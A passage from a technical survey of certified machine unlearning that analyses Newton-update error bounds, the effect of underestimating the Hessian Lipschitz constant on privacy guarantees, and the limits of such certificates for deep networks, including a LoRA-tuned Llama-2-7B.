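In that comparison, the Laplace method gave stronger protection than the Gaussian method, even though ε was 0.75 for both. With either method, only the noise along the line between the two models hides a deletion. In high dimensions, that component of Laplace noise is nearly Gaussian, with a standard deviation of about √d · Δ/ε. With 5,000 parameters, an observer who starts at even odds between the two models could guess correctly about 50.2% of the time against Laplace noise and 65% against Gaussian noise. Most of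 the extra Laplace noise guards against outcomes that almost never occur.

The same ε also gives a weaker guarantee under Gaussian certifiability than under ordinary certification. At ε = 1, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate can detect up to 9.2% of unlearned models under Gaussian certifiability, compared with 2.73% under ordinary certification with δ = 0.0001. A Gaussian ε of 1 corresponds to an ordinary ε of about 3.8 at that δ. Conversely, an ordinary ε of 1 requires noise of 3.19Δ, which corresponds to a Gaussian ε of about 0.31.

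The disagreement comes from whether δ may be positive, not from this difference in meaning, because rescaling ε by a constant cannot make up for a factor of √d. Ordinary (ε, δ)-certified unlearning with any fixed δ above 0 also needs a σ of only a constant times Δ, so one step would be enough there too. In the number of steps, Gaussian certifiability therefore has an advantage only over definitions with δ = 0, although Pandey and colleagues present their result as an advantage over all earlier definitions.

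Both theories permit far fewer deletions than the low-dimensional one. With a million examples and a million parameters, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula n/d^(1/4) of Sekhari and colleagues, which treats μ as constant, allows about 32,000 deletions. The theory of Pandey and colleagues requires m to stay well below n^(1/4), or about 32. The method of Zou and colleagues can approach n^(1/3), or 100, with more steps, and their formula already requires three steps for 15 deletions. These are limits of the proofs, and more deletions may be possible. When Pandey and colleagues raised m from 5 to 50, the difference in loss grew as about m^1.4, while their theorem allows growth as fast as m².

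### Deleted sets that differ from the rest

People do not ask for deletion at random. Requests may come mostly from one country after a change in the law, or concern one sensitive topic. Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, study what such requests do to the Newton update. (This is a different Guo from the lead author of the 2020 method.)

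The distance between w* and w_r depends on the sum of the deleted gradients. All n gradients add up to zero at w*, so the gradients of m randomly chosen examples mostly cancel, and their sum grows only as √m. If the deleted examples resemble one another, their gradients point the same way and the sum grows as m. The error of the Newton update grows with the square of the distance between w* and w_r.

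For example, training with the one-dimensional loss w²/2 + w³/6 − zw on 50 examples with z = 1 and 50 with z = −1 gives the model w = 0. Deleting five of each kind leaves the minimum at 0, and the update is exact. Deleting ten examples with z = 1 moves the minimum to −0.118, and the update misses it by 0.007. Deleting twenty instead moves the minimum to −0.293, and the update misses it by 0.043, six times as far.

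The worst-case bound allows for biased deletions because it uses mL for the sum of the deleted gradients, which covers the case where they all point the same way. The certificate stays valid as long as M holds along the longer path from w* to w_r. Guo and Cao's claim that existing methods assume random deletions and break down without them is therefore too strong for this bound, although biased requests do need more noise than random ones would.

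Their remedy is a trust-region method, which replaces the single step with several shorter ones. Each is a Newton step on the retained loss, cut off at a radius within which the quadratic approximation should be reliable. The method then compares the actual decrease in loss with the predicted decrease. If the actual decrease is less than a tenth of the prediction, the method rejects the step and halves the radius. If the actual decrease is at least nine tenths of the prediction, the method doubles the radius for the next step.

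The experiments used neural networks, for which certification raises further problems. Guo and Cao deleted images mainly from selected classes and compared their method with the single damped step of Zhang and colleagues. The accuracy gap below is the retrained network's F1 score minus the unlearned network's, in percentage points. Guo and Cao's version of F1 equals accuracy.

| Dataset and network | Gap, one step | Gap, trust region | Time, one step | Time, trust region |
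|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three-layer network | 4.18 | 1.37 | 14 s | 48 s |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 9.28 | 3.15 | 48 s | 158 s |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 11.20 | 4.09 | 105 s | 355 s |

The trust-region method cut the gap to about a third and took more than three times as long, but it was still faster than retraining. The two methods did about equally well in a membership test, which is an attempt to tell deleted images from ones the network never saw.

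The proof supports a much smaller improvement. Guo and Cao bound the distance to the retrained model by a quantity that shrinks by a fixed factor with each step. With their CIFAR-10 settings, the ten steps together lower that bound by at most 41%, even if the loss curves equally in every direction. So it is unclear how much of the accuracy would remain if a company set the noise from the proved bound. For a strongly convex loss, the stopping rule from the previous section is safer because it uses the gradient measured after the last step, however unusual the deleted set was.

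### Unlearning without the original data

A company may have erased its training data or received the model from someone else. If nobody stored the Hessian, the company can't compute the curvature of the retained loss, which the Newton update needs. In *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) estimate this curvature from a surrogate dataset of similar examples. They scale the surrogate's average Hessian up to n examples and use it in place of the stored Hessian in the method of Sekhari and colleagues.

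The price is an additional error that depends on the total variation distance TV between the original and surrogate distributions, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for ones that never overlap. Let K be the largest curvature of any example's loss. The two average Hessians then differ by at most 2K · TV. If the datasets are equally large and m is much smaller than n, this adds about

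2K · TV · mL/(μ²n)

to the error bound. The extra term shrinks only as 1/n, so the main advantage of the Newton update disappears unless the surrogate is nearly perfect. Without any update, the bound on the distance is about mL/(μn). The surrogate update has a better bound only if TV is below μ/(2K). For logistic regression with inputs of norm at most 1 and μ = 0.01, K is 0.26, so TV would have to be below about 0.02.

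The certificate also requires the company to know TV, or an upper bound on it, without seeing the original data. Basaran and colleagues estimate it from the trained model. They train a second model on the surrogate data and compare the two models' predictions. They then use the original classifier to generate synthetic inputs and train another network to measure how those differ from the surrogate inputs. Training this last network involves maximizing a formula, and, apart from sampling error, falling short of the maximum gives too small a distance and therefore too little noise. They acknowledge that the practical guarantee may be weaker than the theoretical one, and that they tuned the constants of the loss for each experiment. Their printed noise formula also has L where the lemma of Sekhari and colleagues has L², which makes the noise too small when L exceeds 1.

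Using the surrogate barely reduced accuracy in Basaran and colleagues' tests. In one experiment with a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 features, test accuracy was 77.2% with the surrogate, 77.3% with the original data and 76.9% after retraining. The extra noise did matter for unlearning. For a classifier with one convolutional layer, a score of how closely the unlearned model matched the retrained one was 0.08 with the full noise but 0.05 when they added only as much noise as the original data would have required.

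The method computes the gradient on the retained data from the deleted examples alone, so it also assumes that training reached an exact minimum. If training stopped early and nobody stored the final gradient, the company cannot correct or measure the resulting error.

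## What happens when the Hessian Lipschitz constant is set too low

The noise added after a single Newton step is proportional to the Hessian Lipschitz constant M, so a company that uses a tenth of the true M adds a tenth of the noise that the proof requires. The certificate is then wrong, but nothing in the output shows it. The update runs normally, and the released model predicts more accurately than it would with the required noise.

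### Why the trained model does not reveal M

A company can check most of the other inputs at the trained model w*, including the gradients of the deleted examples and the gradient left when training stopped. In a convex model with a penalty, the penalty guarantees the minimum curvature μ everywhere. But M limits how much the curvature changes between w* and the retrained model w_r, which the company has not computed.

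The one-dimensional example shows that the company cannot determine the Newton update's error from the gradient and Hessian at w* alone. The retained loss is w²/2 + w³/6, which has slope 0.105 and curvature 1.1 at w* = 0.1. The quadratic loss 0.55(w − 0.00455)² has the same slope and curvature at that point, so the Newton update goes to 0.00455 for both. For the quadratic loss, this is exactly the retrained model and needs no noise. For the actual loss, the retrained model is 0, so the update has an error of 0.00455.

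Measuring how fast the curvature changes at w* can also make M too low, because the curvature may change faster elsewhere. In logistic regression, the rate for one example is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), where p is the predicted probability. This is zero at p = 1/2, so a model that predicts 1/2 for every retained example would give a measurement of M = 0. But the rate reaches its largest magnitude when the score moves from 0 to about 1.32, where p is about 79%.

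### The effect on the privacy level

To isolate the effect of M, suppose the company in the one-dimensional example could set its noise from the first error bound, which equals the actual error of 0.00455 there. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the classical formula gives

σ = 0.00455 · √(2 ln(1.25/0.00001)) ≈ 0.022.

The exact condition for Gaussian noise then gives a true ε of 0.75 for this σ. This is below 1 because the classical formula adds more noise than necessary. The table shows the same calculation for values of M that are too low. The last column gives the result of the best possible test for telling the unlearned model from the reference, set to give false alarms for 1% of reference models.

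| M used (true value 1) | σ | True ε | Unlearned models detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.022 | 0.75 | 1.7% |
| 1/2 | 0.011 | 1.6 | 2.8% |
| 1/5 | 0.0044 | 4.5 | 9.8% |
| 1/10 | 0.0022 | 10.4 | 40% |
| 1/27 | 0.00082 | 39 | 99.9% |

A certificate with ε = 1 allows a detection rate of at most 2.7%, so halving M is enough to violate it. With M ten times too low, the two possible centres are about two standard deviations apart. An observer who initially considers them equally likely can guess correctly 85% of the time, compared with 54% when M is correct.

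When M is set too low, the true ε grows faster than the error in M. The privacy loss contains a term D²/(2σ²), where D is the distance between the centres of the two noise distributions. This term is small when the noise is adequate, but it grows with the square of the factor by which M is too low. If M were a hundred times too low, the true ε would be about 300.

### Constants from a formula

The safest source of M is a proof. For least-squares regression, M is 0. For logistic regression, calculus gives the exact constant. Let u = 1 − 2p. The rate at which the curvature changes with the score is then u(1 − u²)/4, which is largest at u = 1/√3, where it equals

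1/(6√3) ≈ 0.096.

Guo and colleagues use 1/4 instead. Chien, Pan and Milenkovic (2022), in *Certified Graph Unlearning*, use 1/4 for both the maximum curvature of the logistic loss and the maximum rate at which that curvature changes. They derive it as the steepest slope of the logistic function, which is exactly the maximum curvature. For the rate of change, 1/4 is 2.6 times larger than necessary but still valid, because the rate equals the curvature times 1 − 2p, and the predicted probability p is between 0 and 1, so this factor is never larger than 1 in size.

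Both values describe how the curvature changes with an example's score. Turning them into a value of M for the parameters requires a limit on the length of the inputs. The Hessian of one example is its curvature multiplied by the matrix xxᵀ, where x is the input. Between two models w and w′, the score changes by at most ‖x‖ · ‖w − w′‖, and the matrix has norm ‖x‖². As Chien and colleagues show, the example's Hessian therefore changes by at most

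γ · ‖x‖³ · ‖w − w′‖,

where γ is the constant for the score. If every input has norm at most 1, M = γ is enough. If inputs have norm 3 and the company treats them as having norm 1, its M is 27 times too low. An unscaled image with 100 fully bright pixels, each with value 1, has norm 10 and raises M by a factor of 1,000.

The same mistake also makes the gradient bound too low. The gradient bound grows in proportion to the norm, and its square appears in the error bound, so for norm 3 the worst-case error bound is too low by a factor of 27 · 9 = 243. In the earlier example of noise in the training loss, the budget of 2.28 covered two removals because the gradient residual was bounded by 1 for each. With inputs of norm 3, that bound would be 243, so the first removal could exceed the budget by a factor of about 100.

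The bound that Guo and colleagues compute from the actual data is much less sensitive to this mistake. It uses the true input matrix and the true Newton step, and relies on a norm of 1 only to limit how far each score can move. For inputs of norm 3, it therefore omits one factor of 3, and the slack in the constant 1/4 and in the rest of their proof covers that factor. A company that uses the largest actual change in any retained score needs no assumption about norms.

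Overlooking the intercept can also make the constant too low. Many linear classifiers implement the intercept as a feature that equals 1 in every record. If a company scales its inputs to norm 1 and then adds this feature, the norm becomes √2. The exact constant rises from 0.096 to 0.272, slightly above 1/4, and the squared gradient bound doubles. With the sharper constants derived earlier, the worst-case residual bound is then about 9% higher than the bound that Guo and colleagues state for inputs of norm 1, so adding this one feature removes all the slack in their theorem.

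Preprocessing can also lengthen inputs less obviously. Chien and colleagues study networks, such as scientific papers linked by citations, and mix each item's features with those of its neighbours before passing them to a linear classifier. The usual mixing rule divides each link's weight by the square roots of the two items' numbers of connections, which can produce features with norm above 1 even if every original input has norm 1. They therefore use a plain average over an item and its neighbours instead. An average of vectors with norm at most 1 also has norm at most 1, so M stays at γ.

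With the usual rule, consider an item with 17 neighbours that have no other links, and suppose all 18 items have the same features with norm 1. Each item also counts itself as a neighbour. After one round of mixing, the central item's features have norm

1/18 + 17/√(18 · 2) ≈ 2.9,

so its contribution to M is about 24 times what the original norms suggest.

### Values found by sampling

When no formula bounds a model's Hessian Lipschitz constant, a company can estimate the constant by computing the Hessian at many points and taking the largest rate of change it finds. This estimate is a lower bound on the true constant, but the proof requires an upper bound.

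The estimate depends on which models the company samples. A logistic regression with very small weights gives every example a score close to 0. If all the sampled models have scores between −0.1 and 0.1, the fastest change in curvature among them is about 0.0125, while the true maximum is 0.096, almost eight times larger. Many training runs start from small weights, so a company that samples only around the starting point could easily make this error.

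Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, estimated similar constants by sampling. They study models that learn a series of tasks and may later be asked to forget whole tasks. In one experiment, they trained the last layers of an image classifier, with 419,684 parameters. They picked 100 random models within a distance of 25 from the starting point and measured the largest and smallest curvature at each. They then rounded the most extreme values cautiously and used them to compute an error bound.

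For one version of their Hessian-based method, this bound was 0.022. The actual distance to the retrained model was 0.004, well within the bound, but the researchers had to retrain to measure it. They also prove a sharper error bound that contains the Hessian Lipschitz constant, but they did not estimate that constant. Instead, they set the noise from a bound that does not need it.

A hundred points are very few for a space with so many dimensions. If the highest curvature occurs in a region that a random point hits 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that all 100 points miss it. A bigger problem is that a random direction in 419,684 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the path between any two given models. A sampled model at a distance of 25 from the start has typically moved only about 0.04 along such a path, so it provides little information about how the curvature changes along the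 path.

Comparing pairs of sampled points has the same weakness. Hu and colleagues estimated the maximum slope of their loss by dividing the difference in loss between two sampled models by the distance between them. If the loss were linear with a gradient of length 1, a random pair would typically give about 0.0015, and the largest result among all 4,950 pairs of 100 points would be about 0.006. Real losses are not linear, but an estimate of M from pairs of Hessians could be too low for the same reason.

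Pairs are more useful for proving that M is too low, because it takes only one pair of Hessians that differ by more than M times the distance between their models. *Certificate-Guided Pruning for Stochastic Lipschitz Optimization* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) applies this idea to a different problem, finding the maximum of an unknown function from noisy measurements. Its method uses a limit on the function's steepness to rule out regions that cannot contain the maximum. If two measurements differ by more than the limit allows, the method doubles the limit and recomputes which regions it can rule out. In the paper's tests, the method performed within 8% of one that knew the true limit, and it could recover from a first guess 100 times too low.

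The certificates in that method are valid only after the last doubling, because an estimate that is too low may rule out the wrong regions. This is a minor problem in a search, which can correct the error before it ends. But a company that uses unlearning has usually released the model by the time it finds a violation, and it cannot recall the copies. Shihab and colleagues recommend starting from an overestimate when certificates must be valid at all times, as they always must in unlearning. Starting from an overestimate requires an upper bound that does not come from sampling.

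### Values chosen by hand

For neural networks, researchers often just choose a value for M. Zhang and colleagues treat both M and their limit on curvature as adjustable settings because finding practical bounds for real tasks can be intractable, and they note that most earlier work does the same. They write that the theorems remain true, but that the choice leads to an "imprecise value of the certification level".

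If the company sets M, the Hessian Lipschitz constant, too low, the proof no longer supports any value of ε that the company can state. The certificate still holds if M is too high, because the true ε is then lower than the stated one. M is more likely to be too low if someone tunes it like other settings, since people usually choose the settings that give the best accuracy on test data, and a lower M always means less noise. Tuning for accuracy alone would push M to zero, so the company has to fix M before it looks at the accuracy of the noisy model.

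Some networks, including those with the common ReLU activation, have losses whose slope has kinks. No finite Hessian Lipschitz constant M exists for these losses, so no hand-picked value can be right.

### When the proof fails but the noise is still enough

Setting the Hessian Lipschitz constant M too low invalidates the proof, but it does not always leak information about the deleted data. The error bounds used in practice are looser than the first bound, and that slack can offset the underestimate of M.

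In the one-dimensional example, the bound of Sekhari and colleagues was 0.19, about 42 times the actual error of 0.00455. The company could therefore set M up to about 42 times too low, and the bound would still cover the actual error. The classical noise formula adds another 30% of margin. With the smaller worst-case bound of 0.048, the bound would still cover the error if M were about ten times too low.

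This protection is accidental, and the company does not know how large it is. It varies between records because the worst-case bound assumes the steepest possible gradient. The deleted example, with z = 10.5, had a gradient almost that steep. If it had z = 1, the update would miss the retrained model by only 0.00005, and the bound of 0.19 would be about 3,900 times too large. An underestimate of M therefore exposes people with unusual records first.

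Sharper bounds reduce the slack. With μ = 1 instead of 0.5, the worst-case bound in the example was 0.006, only 1.3 times the actual error. Methods that fit the noise to the data therefore need a more reliable M than methods that use crude bounds. Audits that simulate attacks, covered in a later section, can estimate how much slack remains in a particular case.

### A check that does not need M

After the update, a company can measure the gradient residual ∇F_r(w̃). Under strong convexity, a model's distance from the minimum is at most the size of its gradient divided by μ, so

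‖w̃ − w_r‖ ≤ ‖∇F_r(w̃)‖/μ.

This limit holds however the company computed w̃ and however fast the curvature changes. In the example, the slope at 0.00455 is 0.00456. With μ = 0.5, the distance is at most 0.0091, twice the actual error. With μ = 1, the limit would be 0.00456, almost exactly the actual error.

The check still depends on μ, but less than the worst-case error bound does. If the company's μ is twice the true value, the limit from the check is half of what it should be, and the worst-case error bound is an eighth of what it should be. A penalty provides a safe μ for any convex loss.

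The check requires one pass over the retained data. With n examples and d parameters, the pass takes on the order of nd operations for a linear model, compared with d³ for inverting the Hessian. For a million examples and 1,000 parameters, each takes about a billion operations, so the check at most roughly doubles the computation needed for the update. A company that has erased its training data and kept only the Hessian cannot run the check. A random sample of the retained data would only give an estimate of the slope.

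The measured slope can also show that the company's M is wrong. The residual is at most (M/2)‖s‖², where s is the Newton step, so the true M satisfies

M ≥ 2‖∇F_r(w̃)‖/‖s‖².

In the example, the step has length 0.0955 and the right-hand side is exactly 1. A company that had assumed M = 0.1 would learn that its value was at least ten times too low. An assumed M that passes this test may still be too low on the remaining stretch between w̃ and w_r, but the limit on the distance does not depend on M being valid there.

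The company should not set the noise level from the measured slope, because the noise level could then reveal something about the deleted examples. Under the stopping rule described earlier, the company avoids this by fixing Δ and the noise level in advance and releasing a model only once the measured slope, ‖∇F_r(w̃)‖, is at most μΔ.

Suppose the company chose Δ = 0.00045 because it believed that M was 0.1. After one Newton step, the slope is 0.00456, well above the limit of 0.5 · 0.00045 ≈ 0.00023, so the company does not release the model. A second Newton step brings the model to 0.00001, where the slope is also about 0.00001. The check now passes, and the company can release the model with σ = 0.0022. The same noise gave an ε of 10.4 after one step, but after two it is more than enough for ε = 1. Because of the check, underestimating M leads to an extra Newton step rather than an invalid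 certificate.

For noise in the training loss, the company can compare the measured residual directly with its budget. This comparison does not need μ, but it does not close the gap in the proof for this kind of noise.

### Safety margins and limited regions

A company that cannot run the check may multiply its estimate of M by a safety factor. A factor of 10 requires ten times as much noise, which the company could offset with about 3.2 times as much data, since the error bound shrinks as 1/n². It is hard to know which factor is large enough. In the example with logistic scores near 0, the sampled value was almost eight times too low, so a factor of 5 would have failed. The value of 1/4 that Guo and colleagues use already includes a safety factor of 2.6, which covers inputs with a norm of up to about 1.37.

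Some losses have no global Hessian Lipschitz constant M. For example, the curvature of w²/2 + w⁴/12 is 1 + w², which changes at a rate of 2|w|, and this rate has no upper limit. Between −R and R, M = 2R is valid. A local bound like this is enough if the whole line segment from w* to w_r stays inside the region where the bound holds.

The company does not know w_r, but it knows that w_r is within ‖∇F_r(w*)‖/μ of w*. If w* = 0.1 for this loss, the slope is about 0.1003 and μ is 1, so w_r is between about −0.0003 and 0.2003, and M = 0.401 is safe. The same calculation works in many dimensions, with a ball around w* instead of an interval, as long as the company can prove an upper bound on M over the whole ball.

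This region depends on the deleted examples through w*, so computing M from it raises the same privacy problem as computing the noise from the measured slope. A fixed region avoids the problem. For linear classifiers with a penalty, w* and w_r both have norm at most C/μ, where C bounds the gradient of the prediction loss, so the ball of that radius around the origin can serve as the region for every request.

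For neural networks, researchers usually have to assume that the region is large enough to contain the retrained model. Hu and colleagues assume that all the models in their procedure, including those that retraining would produce, stay within a fixed distance of the starting point. This is plausible for very wide networks, which move little during training, but nobody can confirm it for the retrained model without retraining. If the retrained model w_r lies outside the region, even a correct regional M does not bound how fast the Hessian changes on the last part of the path.

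### Recalculating a certificate

If a company learns after releasing a model that its M was too low, it can work out what guarantee still holds without repeating the update. The released model and σ stay the same, and only the error bound Δ changes. If the true M is k times the old one, the company multiplies Δ by k and solves the exact condition for Gaussian noise for a new ε. The table of privacy levels in the one-dimensional example uses this calculation.

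Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, prove a similar result for a method that takes noisy gradient steps on the retained data. Their certificate relies on an estimate of the distance between the original and retrained models instead of on M. They make this estimate before any deletion request arrives, by training ten pairs of models with the same random seeds and data order. One model in each pair trains on all the data. For the other, they replace some examples, for instance a random tenth, with retained examples. They then choose a cautious value from the ten distances.

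If this estimate later turns out to be too low by a factor k, they recalculate the certificate for the same run. Their conversion formulas simplify to

√(a + ε_new) − √a = k · (√(a + ε_old) − √a), with a = ln(1/δ).

With δ = 0.00001, doubling the distance raises ε from 1 to about 2.0, and multiplying it by ten raises ε to about 11.9. As with the Newton update, ε grows faster than the mistake once the mistake is large.

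The factor can be large if the company receives requests it didn't expect. For a network trained on MNIST digits, Dolgova and Stich used a distance of 0.5 for deleting a random tenth of the data and 3 for deleting all images of one digit. They warn that the estimate must be repeated when the kind of deletion changes. If a company used 0.5 for a request to delete all images of one digit, its estimate would be too low by a factor of six, and a stated ε of 30 would become about 460.

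A new estimate may also be too low. If one training run in ten exceeds a given distance, there is a 35% chance that all ten measured runs fall below it. The probability that the true distance exceeds the estimate adds to δ, and ten runs are too few to show that this probability is close to 0.00001. Dolgova and Stich therefore present their certificates as conditional on the estimate.

Recalculation is most useful before release, when the company can still correct the mistake by adding more noise to the model it already has. In the one-dimensional example, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.0219 to a model that already has noise of 0.0022 gives a total of 0.022, the amount needed for the correct M. After release, the same correction protects only against people who did not save the first version. Anyone who saved it can still examine a model with an ε of 10.4.

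## Applying the method to deep networks

The error bound for the Newton update requires a strongly convex loss, a finite Hessian Lipschitz constant M and a single retrained model w_r. Most neural networks have none of these. Some researchers have modified the Newton update so that a bound still holds for networks, and others have used a different method.

### Why the proof breaks down

Most of the difficulties appear in a network with only two weights, a and b, which multiplies its input by a and then by b. If the target output for the input 1 is 1, the squared-error loss is (ab − 1)².

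Every pair of weights with ab = 1 is a minimum, including (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (−1, −1). Retraining may end at any of them, so an unlearned model can make the right predictions and still be far from the retrained weights w_r. At (1, 1) the curvature is 4 in one direction and 0 along the curve of minima, so the Hessian has no inverse.

Away from the minima, the curvature can be negative. At (0.1, 0.1), it is −1.94 along the line a = b. A Newton step moves toward a point where the gradient is zero, whether or not that point is a minimum. From (0.1, 0.1), the step goes to about (−0.002, −0.002), next to a saddle point at (0, 0), and the loss rises from 0.98 to 1.00.

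The activation function can cause a further problem. The very common ReLU activation outputs max(0, x). If a single weight w has the loss (max(0, w) − 1)², the slope is 0 for negative w and 2(w − 1) for positive w, so it jumps from 0 to −2 at w = 0. The proof of the error bound integrates the Hessian along a line to get the change in the gradient. From w = −0.5 to w = 0.5, this integral is +1, but the gradient changes by −1. No finite M can account for such a jump. Smooth activations such as softplus avoid it, and a finite M then exists within any bounded region.

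### Near-singular Hessians

A curvature close to zero is as harmful as one of exactly zero, because dividing by it produces a very large step. In *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks*, Bui, Lu and colleagues (2024) examined a small convolutional network with 20,728 parameters, trained to recognise clothing in the FashionMNIST dataset. The network's Hessian had many eigenvalues (curvatures along its principal directions) at or near zero, and the Hessian's rank fell during training. They cite earlier work that found the same pattern in other networks.

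They then deleted a random 80% of the training images with a Newton step, trying two standard remedies for a singular Hessian. The pseudoinverse leaves out directions with exactly zero curvature, and damping adds a small multiple of the identity matrix, here 0.001, to the Hessian. Test accuracy was 84.9% after retraining, but 9.5% with the pseudoinverse and 8.9% with damping, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. The average step length was about 3,700 with the pseudoinverse and 840 with damping.

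A third method, cubic regularisation, took a step of length 0.36 and reached 85.2%. It sets the damping to M/2 times the length of the step. This requires a value for M, but no valid one exists for this network because it uses ReLU. Bui and colleagues leave an (ε, δ) guarantee to future work. With the full Hessian, the method took 6,355 seconds, about a hundred times as long as retraining. A version using random batches took 36 seconds.

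The same researchers applied the random-batch version to the language model Llama-2-7B, which they had fine-tuned to sort news articles by topic. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. These matrices had 1.06 million parameters. Deleting one of the four topics in stages took 85 seconds per request, compared with 4,792 seconds for retraining. The unlearned model's test accuracy was 70.3%, and the retrained model's was 70.6%. However, the unlearned model still classified 16% of the deleted articles correctly, while the retrained model classified none of them correctly.

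The full Hessian of those 1.06 million parameters is singular at any minimum of the unpenalised loss because of how LoRA changes the weights. It adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix, and doubling one factor while halving the other leaves the product unchanged, as with a and b above. In a transformer, the value and output matrices of each attention head also affect the result only through their product, so language models have flat directions even without LoRA. A penalty on large weights adds little curvature in these directions, and none in some of them.

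### Damping and a bounded region

Zhang and colleagues change both the update and the training so that they can prove a bound without convexity. The update adds damping λ to the Hessian:

w̃ = w* − (H + λI)⁻¹∇F_r(w*).

If λ is larger than the norm of the Hessian H, every eigenvalue of H + λI is positive. The inverse of H + λI then has norm 1/(λ + λ_min), where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of H and may be negative.

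Training keeps the norm of the weights at or below a limit C. Whenever a gradient step pushes the norm above C, the procedure moves the weights back to the nearest point within the limit. The weights of the original and retrained models are therefore at most 2C apart, even if the loss has many minima.

The rest follows the earlier proof. With e = w* − w_r, the damped update gives

w̃ − w_r = (H + λI)⁻¹ ∫₀¹ [λI + H − H(w* − te)] e dt.

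The bracket has norm at most λ + Mt‖e‖, so the integral has norm at most λ‖e‖ + (M/2)‖e‖². Inserting 2C for ‖e‖ gives

‖w̃ − w_r‖ ≤ 2C(MC + λ)/(λ + λ_min).

This bound does not depend on n or m, so it does not shrink as the dataset grows, unlike the bound for convex losses, which shrinks as 1/n².

The bound also does not show that the update brings the model closer to the retrained one when MC ≥ λ_min. In that case, the fraction (MC + λ)/(λ + λ_min) is at least 1, so the bound is at least 2C. The original model is already within 2C of the retrained one, because 2C is the diameter of the ball. The condition MC ≥ λ_min always holds for a network with a flat or negatively curved direction, because λ_min ≤ 0. Raising λ lowers the bound towards 2C, but only because it shrinks the update towards zero.

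The bound can fall below 2C only if the curvature of the loss at w* exceeds MC in every direction. Even then, the bound stays above C, because the theorem requires λ to exceed every eigenvalue of H.

### The LiSSA recursion

To avoid inverting a huge matrix, Zhang and colleagues use LiSSA, an algorithm that Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan published in 2017. It rests on the geometric series, which turns division by a number a into repeated multiplication:

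1/a = (1/S) · [1 + (1 − a/S) + (1 − a/S)² + …].

For a = 2 and S = 10, the first eleven terms give 0.457, and the full series gives 0.5. Matrices obey the same formula. Let g be the average gradient of the deleted examples at w*. The recursion starts from p_0 = g and repeats

p_j = g + p_{j−1} − (1/S)(H_j + λI)p_{j−1},

where H_j is the Hessian of a randomly drawn retained example or batch. After s rounds, the updated model is

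w̃ = w* + (m/((n − m)S)) · p_s.

A computer can multiply a Hessian by a vector without forming the matrix, using about as much computation as a gradient requires. LiSSA uses these products to approximate the inverse Hessian times a vector. On the one network small enough for Zhang and colleagues to compute the exact inverse, LiSSA was 470 times faster than the exact computation.

The scale S must be at least the norm of every example's damped Hessian. If S is less than half of some curvature, the terms of the series grow. A larger S requires more rounds of the recursion, roughly several times S/a in a direction with curvature a. The CIFAR-10 settings were λ = 200, S = 20,000 and s = 1,000 rounds. In a flat direction the damped curvature is 200, so S/a is 100 and 1,000 rounds are enough.

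LiSSA introduces an error of its own. Let K be the largest curvature of any example's loss. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the corrected theorem adds no more than

(32√(ln(d/ρ)) · (λ + K)/(λ + λ_min) + 1/8) · KC

to the bound, provided that s is large enough. The original paper had omitted both the factor (λ + K) and the condition on s. In a footnote, Zhang and colleagues attribute the mistake to misread notation and write that it does not affect their conclusions.

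The correction does affect the advice to raise λ, however. The main part of this term previously approached zero as λ grew, but the extra factor keeps the term from falling below 32√(ln(d/ρ)) · KC. If K is 1, that minimum is many times the diameter of the ball. The true error must be far smaller. With λ = 10,000 and K = 1, the exact inverse has a norm of about 0.0001, but for a million parameters the theorem's bound on the error in approximating it is at least 59. The failure probability ρ also has to be added to the certificate's δ.

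### The bound compared with measured distances

Zhang and colleagues computed the bound for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and retrained the network to measure the actual distance. They set the ball's radius C to 20, so its diameter is 40.

| Damping λ | Printed error bound | Distance to the retrained model | Distance without the limit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,078 | 26.51 | 46.89 |
| 10 | 390 | 26.18 | 46.76 |
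| 100 | 78.5 | 26.17 | 46.72 |
| 1,000 | 47.0 | 26.17 | 46.71 |
| 10,000 | 43.8 | 26.17 | 46.70 |

Every bound in the table is above 40. The measured distance hardly changes with λ, and it is smallest where damping shrinks the update to almost nothing. Nearly all of the measured distance of 26 must therefore be the distance between the original and retrained networks, which the update did not reduce.

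Even at λ = 0, stopping LiSSA early probably prevented enormous steps like those Bui and colleagues observed. After 1,000 rounds with S = 20,000, the approximate inverse is at most about 0.05 in a flat direction, equivalent to a damping of about 20.

The five printed bounds fit the expression 43.5 + 3,503/(λ + 0.1). This is the form of the uncorrected theorem with λ_min set to 0.1, although nothing suggests that the network had positive curvature in every direction. With K = 1, the corrected theorem would give a bound above 640 in every row, and about 2,400 for a network with a million parameters.

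In the last column of the table, the two models trained without the limit are 46.7 apart. Two points in a ball of radius 20 can be at most 40 apart, so at least one of the models is outside the ball. With the limit in place, training probably ended on the surface of the ball, where the gradient is usually not zero, but the proof assumes that the gradient of the retained loss is zero at w_r.

The basic theorem fails without that assumption. Suppose every example has the loss (w − 10)²/2 and w must stay between −1 and 1. The trained and retrained models are both w = 1, so a deletion should change nothing. At w = 1, the gradient is −9 and the curvature is 1. With λ = 2, the damped step is 9/3 = 3, which moves the model to 4, a distance of 3 from the retrained model. Since M = 0 and C = 1, the theorem's bound on that distance is only 2 · 2/3 ≈ 1.33.

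Moving the updated model back into the ball would make 2C a valid bound again, but so would leaving the original model unchanged. Zhang and colleagues also prove a version of the result for training that stops early, which adds a term for a leftover gradient of size G. This could in principle cover models on the surface of the ball, but a company would have to retrain to measure G at w_r. The proof also still computes the gradient on the retained data from the deleted examples alone, which leaves out the leftover gradient at w*.

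### Budgets and results in 2024

To keep the networks accurate, Zhang and colleagues chose the noise first and then calculated the resulting ε and δ. They report values of ε from 100 to 5,000, with δ at 0.1 or above. When they tested the trade-off with accuracy, they fixed either δ = 0.1 or ε = 1,000. At ε = 1,000, e^ε is about 10^434, so the certificate does not rule out a test that detects every unlearned model and almost never gives a false alarm.

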